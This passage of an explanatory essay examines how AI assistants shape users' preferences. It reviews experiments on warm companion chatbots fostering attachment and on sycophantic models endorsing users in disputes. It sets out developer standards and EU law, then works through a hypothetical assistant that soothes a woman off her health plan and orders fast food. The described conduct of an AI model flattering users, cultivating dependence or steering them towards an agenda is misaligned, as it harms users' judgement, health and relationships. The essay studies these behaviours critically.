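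The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five strengths. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model had access to their earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and took a final survey a month later. The table compares the warmer versions with the colder ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What people reported | Warmer versions compared with colder ones | Over the four weeks |
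|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7 points higher on average | The lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No significant difference | The comparison stayed stable |
| Sadness when the conversations ended | 6 points higher on average | Rose for everyone, faster with warmer versions |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10 points higher on average | Fell for everyone, faster with warmer versions |

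A developer who collected ratings only after the first conversation would have overestimated the warmer versions' long-run lead almost threefold. Kirk and colleagues criticize AI training more generally for typically relying on people's immediate approval.

They describe the overall pattern as a separation of "liking" from "wanting", which psychologists also see in addiction. People enjoyed the warmer versions less over time but became more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. If people had just learned that the AI was good company, their enjoyment should not have fallen. Novelty also wears off in human friendships, but people who grow more attached to a friend usually feel better understood, whereas these people came to feel less understood by the AI. Four weeks of conversations brought no discernible benefit to people's mental and social health.

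The effects are modest, however. Six points out of 100 is far from dependence, and most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Reliance, which here covers wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on its advice, was also affected more by the topic than by the model's warmth. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher than those who discussed politics, while warmth added only 2.7 points.

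The results probably matter for ordinary assistants as well as products sold as companions. Attachment was strongest at moderate warmth, and, by the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already somewhat warmer than the unmodified Llama. A third of the participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose assistants.

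### Flattering advice that people preferred

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied AI models that tell people they are in the right. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had voted that every writer was at fault, but on average the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

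In the main experiment, 800 people each talked with an AI for eight rounds about a real conflict from their own lives. The researchers randomly gave them either a sycophantic model, which endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, or one that did so less readily. Afterwards, those with the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. These differences were about 1 point and half a point, respectively, on a seven-point scale. In a second experiment, 804 people read a single AI reply to an invented dispute and answered as if they were the person involved. The corresponding differences were 62% and 28%.

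People also rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher for quality, trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer training on those ratings would make the problem worse, even if the raters were sincere.

The claim that the flattery served people badly is well supported for the invented disputes, because readers had already judged the person to be at fault. It is less certain for the real disputes, where nobody had heard the other side and some participants may have owed no apology. The experiments also measured judgements and intentions straight after one exchange, so they do not show whether people later apologised or whether the effect lasted until the next day.

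The comparison is also limited because everyone received a reply from an AI. Relative to the inaction baseline, the sycophantic model may have hardened people's positions, the other model may have softened them, or both. The other model mentioned the opposing party and their point of view more often, so it may have made some people readier to apologise than they would have been on their own, an influence most people would welcome. A third group that thought about the conflict without any AI could have shown which of these happened.

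### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

An earlier experiment had a better comparison group and showed a more clearly welcome influence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and the evidence for it. One group then discussed it with the language model GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds, while a control group talked to the model about something unrelated. In the first group, belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later.

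This is the reverse of what happened to Bob, whose assistant turned him into a believer. People whom an AI has talked out of a theory may also approve of the change only because they no longer believe the theory. A better reason to welcome the change is that the model argued from evidence, and a professional fact-checker found that nearly all of a sample of its claims were true. The experiment measured a belief, though, so it doesn't show whether people's aims changed too.

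The same persuasive ability can make false claims more convincing. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists influence and manipulation among the malicious uses of AI and reports that, in experiments, AI-generated content can be as effective as content written by people.

These experiments provide more evidence about people's beliefs, intentions and feelings towards an AI than about whether it changes what they want from their work, health or friendships. The smartphone trials tracked behaviour for longer, but studied habits people had already formed.

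### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Developers have had to set standards without that evidence. Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how it wants them to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to consider what users are asking for, the goals behind the request and the standards they would take for granted. Claude should also respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives and give weight to their long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

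Under the constitution's test of reflective endorsement, users may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse if they thought about it. If someone asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn to write it, Claude can simply supply it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Askell and colleagues also rule out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's reasoning. They suggest treating it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable telling the person how it was influencing them.

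This standard goes further than the "as judged by themselves" test, since a user's satisfaction is not enough to meet it. But "on reflection" doesn't specify when the user reflects. A lonely man might reject heavy reliance on an AI before he starts using it and endorse that reliance a year later, after thinking carefully both times.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act well when their instructions don't cover a situation. One of the revised Spec's five main values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The Spec also has a new section on how models should use earlier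 conversations and stored memories to understand what someone prefers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage saying that a model can point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but should not act as though the user had already changed their mind. If the user still wants to send the email, the instruction still applies. Mowshowitz also reads the new section on context as telling models not to let a user's history override the details of a request.

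OpenAI's test is therefore closer to following the user's present instruction, after giving them a chance to reflect. Anthropic's approach differs in emphasis, because Askell and colleagues also tell Claude to voice its concerns about a user's choice and then respect it. Both companies would have an assistant mention the likely regret and then send the email. They could differ over reliance, where a user may never give an instruction that settles the matter. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with hard cases.

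OpenAI also has a rule that bears on how a model influences users before they give an instruction. OpenAI's summary of an earlier version says that models should avoid "steering users with an agenda". Without a rule like this, a model could talk a user into giving an instruction and then faithfully carry it out.

Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may fall short of the constitution. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec.

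### What the European Union prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, sets a legal limit on influence. Its first prohibition covers an AI system only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
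- As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A second prohibition covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but does not mention the decision the person would otherwise have taken. Companies that break either prohibition risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

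The law compares what people decided with what they would have decided without the manipulation, so it uses a version of the inaction baseline. That comparison alone would rule out far too much influence. The people who gave up a conspiracy theory may have later made decisions they would not otherwise have made, but accurate evidence improves people's ability to make informed decisions.

It is less clear how the law applies to a model that learned to flatter because users rewarded it. The Act's preamble says that the harm need not be intentional. But the first condition refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, and a developer could argue that flattery learned in training is not purposeful. A regulator could reply that the developer knew about the flattery from its own tests and released the model anyway.

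### What would show a breach

Each standard calls for different evidence.

| Standard | Test | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Would the user endorse the influence or reliance on reflection? | Users object once they know how the assistant influenced them and have had time to think |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Did the assistant follow the user's own decision, after raising what they might have overlooked? | Records show the assistant acting on its own prediction, or steering the user towards an agenda |
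| Article 5, first prohibition | Did manipulation lead to a harmful decision that the person would not otherwise have taken? | A comparison with similar people who did not face the technique, together with proof of impairment and significant harm |

A breach of the Model Spec is easiest to find when an assistant ignores an instruction, because the conversation records it. Steering is harder to detect because each reply in a long conversation may look reasonable. The bias may appear only when someone compares thousands of conversations, for example by checking whether an assistant recommends its owner's products more often than a neutral adviser would.

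Researchers could apply Anthropic's test to the companionship trial by telling participants that the warmer versions were no more helpful and that a month of conversations had not improved people's health. They could then ask participants whether they were content to have become attached. In the flattery experiment, they could tell people that the model had been set up to agree with them, then ask them to judge their conflict again. Ratings of the original replies don't answer either question, because the raters didn't know what had influenced them.

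The European rule requires evidence of what a person would have decided without the AI's influence. Suppose a lender's chatbot uses a deceptive technique on a random half of its customers. Of every 100 customers who face the technique, 30 take out an expensive loan, compared with 20 of every 100 who don't. The technique therefore led at least ten in every 100 to borrow. But for any one of the 30 borrowers, we can conclude from these figures only that the chance they would otherwise have refused is at least one in three. For a court to be more than 50% sure about one borrower from such figures alone, the technique would have to more than double the rate of borrowing. A regulator has an easier task, since the prohibition also covers distorting the behaviour of groups.

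A borrower's testimony would add little to the figures. People in the kidney study often reversed their answers when no one was trying to influence them, so someone who says "I would never have done this before" may be sincere but wrong about the cause.

None of the published effects described here clearly amounts to a breach of Article 5. The flattery experiment's method comes closest to what proving a breach would require, because it randomly assigned people to an influence and measured a change in their intentions. But failing to apologize once is rarely a significant harm, and the experiment did not establish what people would have intended without an AI. Harm would be easier to show if a chatbot encouraged a user to stop taking essential medicine, although the regulator would still have to show that the user would otherwise have continued.

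Developers are in a better position than regulators to collect this evidence because they have the conversation records and can give different versions of a model to randomly chosen users. They could also ask new users how much they want to rely on an assistant and what kinds of influence they would object to, then compare the answers with what happens over the following year. They have to ask before the assistant has had time to influence their answers.

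## One AI assistant judged by each rule

Suppose the developers of Alice's AI assistant asked her to rate its behaviour before it could influence her, and again afterwards. The ratings below are invented so that every rule can be applied to the same facts.

Alice's health problems are real. For ten weeks, the assistant does one of three things. Under "Keep", it holds her to her health plan. Under "Soothe", it talks her out of her worries in week 1 and orders fast food throughout. Under "Nothing", it stays out of her meals. Her outlook changes only under "Soothe", starting in week 2.

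| Score per week | Keep | Soothe | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| By her original outlook | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| By her new outlook | 3 | 9 | 5 |

### Adding up the scores

If her original outlook scores all ten weeks, as in the initial-reward objective, Keep gets 60, Nothing 50 and Soothe 10.

If each week is scored by the outlook she has that week, Keep still gets 60. Soothe gets 82, with 1 for the first week and 9 for each of the other nine. The winner depends on the length of the trial, since Keep would win by 12 to 10 over two weeks and Soothe would win by 19 to 18 over three.

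If everything is scored by her final outlook, Soothe gets 90, because she now gives even the first week a 9. Keep again gets 60. It would get only 30 by the new outlook, but she never adopts that outlook if the assistant keeps her to her plan. Bykvist (2006) argues in *Prudence for changing selves* that people deciding what to do should ignore the opinions they would have of one life while leading another.

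For a weighted average of her selves, let w be the original self's weight in the life where the assistant soothes her. Soothe then scores

10w + 90(1 − w) = 90 − 80w

which is more than Keep's 60 if w is below 0.375. If all ten weeks count equally, the original self has only one of them, so w is 0.1 and Soothe wins with 82. If the new outlook could also score Keep, contrary to Bykvist's principle, Soothe would win whenever w was below about 0.545. The principle therefore makes it harder to justify soothing her.

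All these comparisons between Keep and Soothe, except the one made entirely by Alice's original outlook, assume that the two outlooks share a scale. Suppose the new Alice uses smaller numbers, so that her scores are 1.5, 4.5 and 2.5. Her ranking is the same, but Soothe now gets 41.5 by the outlook of each moment and 45 by her final outlook. Keep wins on both, and on the weighted average at any weight.

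The natural shifts objective uses the outlook she would have had without the assistant, which is her original one, so Keep beats Soothe by 60 to 10. Keep also wins if the assistant looks only one week ahead, or if it may not influence her at all. But if she would have changed in week 2 anyway, Keep would score 33 and Soothe 82 under natural shifts. The ban on influence would then permit Soothe, because it leaves her outlook as it would have been, and forbid Keep if it preserved her old outlook.

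### Asking for her approval

Under the "as judged by themselves" test, we compare each option with Nothing after the ten weeks. Alice prefers what happened by 60 to 50 if she kept to her plan, and by 90 to 50 if the assistant soothed her. Both options pass, assuming that the soothed Alice is glad of the soothing as well as the burgers. Paul and Sunstein found the same indeterminacy in life-changing decisions. In Bykvist's own example, neither option passes, because the person will prefer being unmarried if they marry and being married if they don't.

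Kanwal and Tran's reflective endorsement constraint gives a similar result. They measure dissatisfaction by whether the final Alice would have preferred some readily available alternative. She would not after Keep or Soothe, but she would after Nothing, because her original outlook gives Keep 10 points more than Nothing.

Soothe fails the two-sided test because beforehand she prefers Nothing to it by 50 to 10. Keep passes because she has the same outlook at both times. Pettigrew's version replaces her outlook at each time with a weighted average of her outlooks before and after. His example gives three quarters of the weight to whichever self is judging. With those weights, Soothe scores 30 beforehand and 70 afterwards, so it fails because it must score above 50 both times. It would pass only if the original self had less than half the weight both times.

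Unanimity against doing nothing is even stricter. Soothe fails by her original outlook, and Keep fails by her new one, scoring 30 against 50 for doing nothing. She would not hold the new outlook if the assistant kept to the plan, but Carroll and colleagues count every outlook the assistant could bring about. Keep would pass if the assistant were unable to soothe her.

No mixture of Keep and Soothe weeks avoids a net loss by both outlooks. Compared with Nothing, a Keep week gains 1 point by the original outlook and a Soothe week loses 4, so a mixture needs at least four Keep weeks for every Soothe week to avoid a net loss. By the new outlook, a Keep week loses 2 points and a Soothe week gains 4, so a mixture can have at most two Keep weeks for every Soothe week.

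### Rules that need more than the scores

Improvement sequences, the chains of changes that a person welcomes at each step, favour whichever outlook came first. Alice refuses to switch to fast food, by 6 to 1, if she is used to her plan, and refuses to switch back, by 9 to 3, if she is used to fast food. Von Weizsäcker would ask whether smaller steps, such as one takeaway a week, lead from one diet to the other but not back again. The six scores don't show this, because they cover no diets in between.

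The long-run criterion gives priority to the plans people make when temptation is distant. It supports the original Alice if her old view would return. To test this, the developers could stop the soothing for two weeks and ask her on a calm morning what she wants to eat next month. If she wants to go back to her plan, she had a lasting aim that the soothing suppressed, and the criterion favours Keep. If she still plans to eat burgers, it favours Soothe. The same experiment could change the result of judging by her final outlook. If her worries came back in week 11, she would then give the ten weeks of soothing 10 points instead of 90.

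Sunstein sorts nudges into three groups. In the first, people already have clear preferences. In the second, they have a self-control problem. In the third, they would be content with the results of more than one nudge, or the nudge itself produces the preferences by which they judge it. If Alice orders a burger after a bad day and regrets it the next morning, she has a self-control problem. Once the assistant has soothed her, her case belongs to the third group, and we can't tell from her contentment which option was better for her.

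If we judge preferences by their content, her health matters even if she now cares little about it, which counts against Soothe. This doesn't mean the assistant should refuse every burger, since Nussbaum wants people to be able to eat well but also free not to.

Under a test by process, the verdict depends on what the assistant did in week 1. It might have gone through Alice's test results with her, explained the risks and helped her decide how many years of careful eating she would accept for a longer life. Or it might have changed the subject whenever she mentioned her doctor, and told her that worrying was worse for her than salt. Either approach could produce the same six scores. Keswani and colleagues argue that developers need to know how a preference changed before deciding whether to follow it. They would count a later answer that reflects a well-formed preference, but might discount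 one given without considering all the available information. They add that users will lose trust in a system that misses legitimate changes, so an assistant that ignored the careful conversation and held Alice to her old plan would also be at fault.

Elster would ask whether she had chosen the change or at least noticed it, and Callard would ask whether she had been working towards it. These questions are hard to settle from a transcript, because a kind remark from the assistant may either help a frightened person think or stop her from thinking.

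### Changing one fact at a time

Now suppose one of these things is also true:

- Her worries were unfounded, because the laboratory had mixed up the samples.
- She had asked the assistant to talk her out of her worries.
- The assistant's maker earns a commission on every fast-food order.

The table shows the original verdicts and how each fact changes them. "Same" means the verdict does not change. The points in the fourth column show how much she would have to value having her request granted.

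| Rule | Original case | Worries unfounded | She asked for it | Maker profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original outlook | Keep, 60 to 10 | Same | Soothe, if worth over 50 points | Same |
| Outlook she would have had anyway | Keep, 60 to 10 | Same | Soothe, if worth over 50 points | Same |
| Outlook of each moment | Soothe, 82 to 60 | Same | Same | Same |
| Final outlook | Soothe, 90 to 60 | Same | Same | Same |
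| Weighted average of selves | Soothe, if the original self's weight is below 0.375 | Soothe at any weight | Soothe more likely | Same |
| Approval afterwards | Both pass | Only Soothe passes | Same | Soothe may fail |
| Two-sided test | Only Keep passes | Only Soothe passes | Both pass, if worth over 40 points | Same |
| Unanimity against doing nothing | Neither passes | Same | Soothe passes, if worth at least 40 points | Same |
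| Unambiguous choice | No verdict | Soothe | Soothe, if worth over 50 points | Same |
| Improvement sequences | Whichever outlook came first | Soothe, once she knows | Soothe, if worth over 50 points | Same |
| Long-run plan | Keep, if her old view would return | Soothe | Soothe, if she asks consistently | Same |
| Test by content | Against Soothe | No objection to Soothe | Same | Same |
| Test by process | Depends on how the assistant persuaded her | Soothe, if it showed her the evidence | Soothe, if its methods were honest | More reason to doubt Soothe |

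**Unfounded worries.** Suppose the two outlooks differed only because of the mistaken belief, so that the original Alice would have given the new outlook's scores had she known the truth. The verdicts of the approval tests and Pettigrew's average then change, because both use an informed person's judgement. Both before and after the change in outlook, an informed Alice rates Soothe at 90, Nothing at 50 and Keep at 30.

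The other totals stay the same because they use the scores she actually gave. An assistant that followed her original outlook would hold a healthy woman to a diet she had adopted by mistake. Carroll and colleagues mention a remedy, scoring every step as the person would if their beliefs were correct. The scores would then be the same under every outlook, and Soothe would win on all the totals and under unanimity. But the developers would need to know which of her beliefs were false, and in this case the laboratory didn't know either.

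The assistant doesn't deserve much credit for being right by luck. If it was willing to say whatever calmed her, it would have told a sick woman the same thing.

**A request to be changed.** Alice might say in advance that she worries too much and wants help to stop. This is a higher-order preference, and it changes none of the totals if her weekly scores stay as they are.

Suppose instead that Soothe gets a bonus under her original outlook because she asked for it. Under that outlook, a bonus of 40 points gives Soothe the same score as Nothing, and a bonus of 50 gives it the same score as Keep. The developers would have to find out how much the request is worth to her, and she may not know. Her request is also evidence about the weights in Pettigrew's average, because someone who asks to become less anxious probably gives the less anxious self a good deal of weight.

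The request matters most in the test by process. It removes the objection that she didn't choose the change, but it doesn't permit the assistant to lie to her. A woman who asks for help with worrying may still want to eat well, and if she does, Soothe goes beyond her request.

**A commission.** Hardly any verdict changes when the maker profits, because her scores don't measure who earns money from her meals. Approval afterwards is an exception, because it requires her to be glad of the influence itself. If she learned about the commission, she might still enjoy the burgers but resent how she came to want them. Profit doesn't prove that the assistant manipulated her, but it is a reason to read the week 1 conversation more closely.

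Carroll and colleagues point out that it is hard to avoid undesirable influence even when a system is designed purely for its users' welfare, and that commercial pressure makes it harder. In the example, little or no such pressure may be needed. If the developers added the maker's profit to the total as scored by Alice's original outlook, the assistant would switch to Soothe only if the orders were worth more than 5 points a week. If they trained it on her satisfaction at each moment, it would soothe her even without a commission. The maker could then collect the money and truthfully say that profit had played no part in the training.
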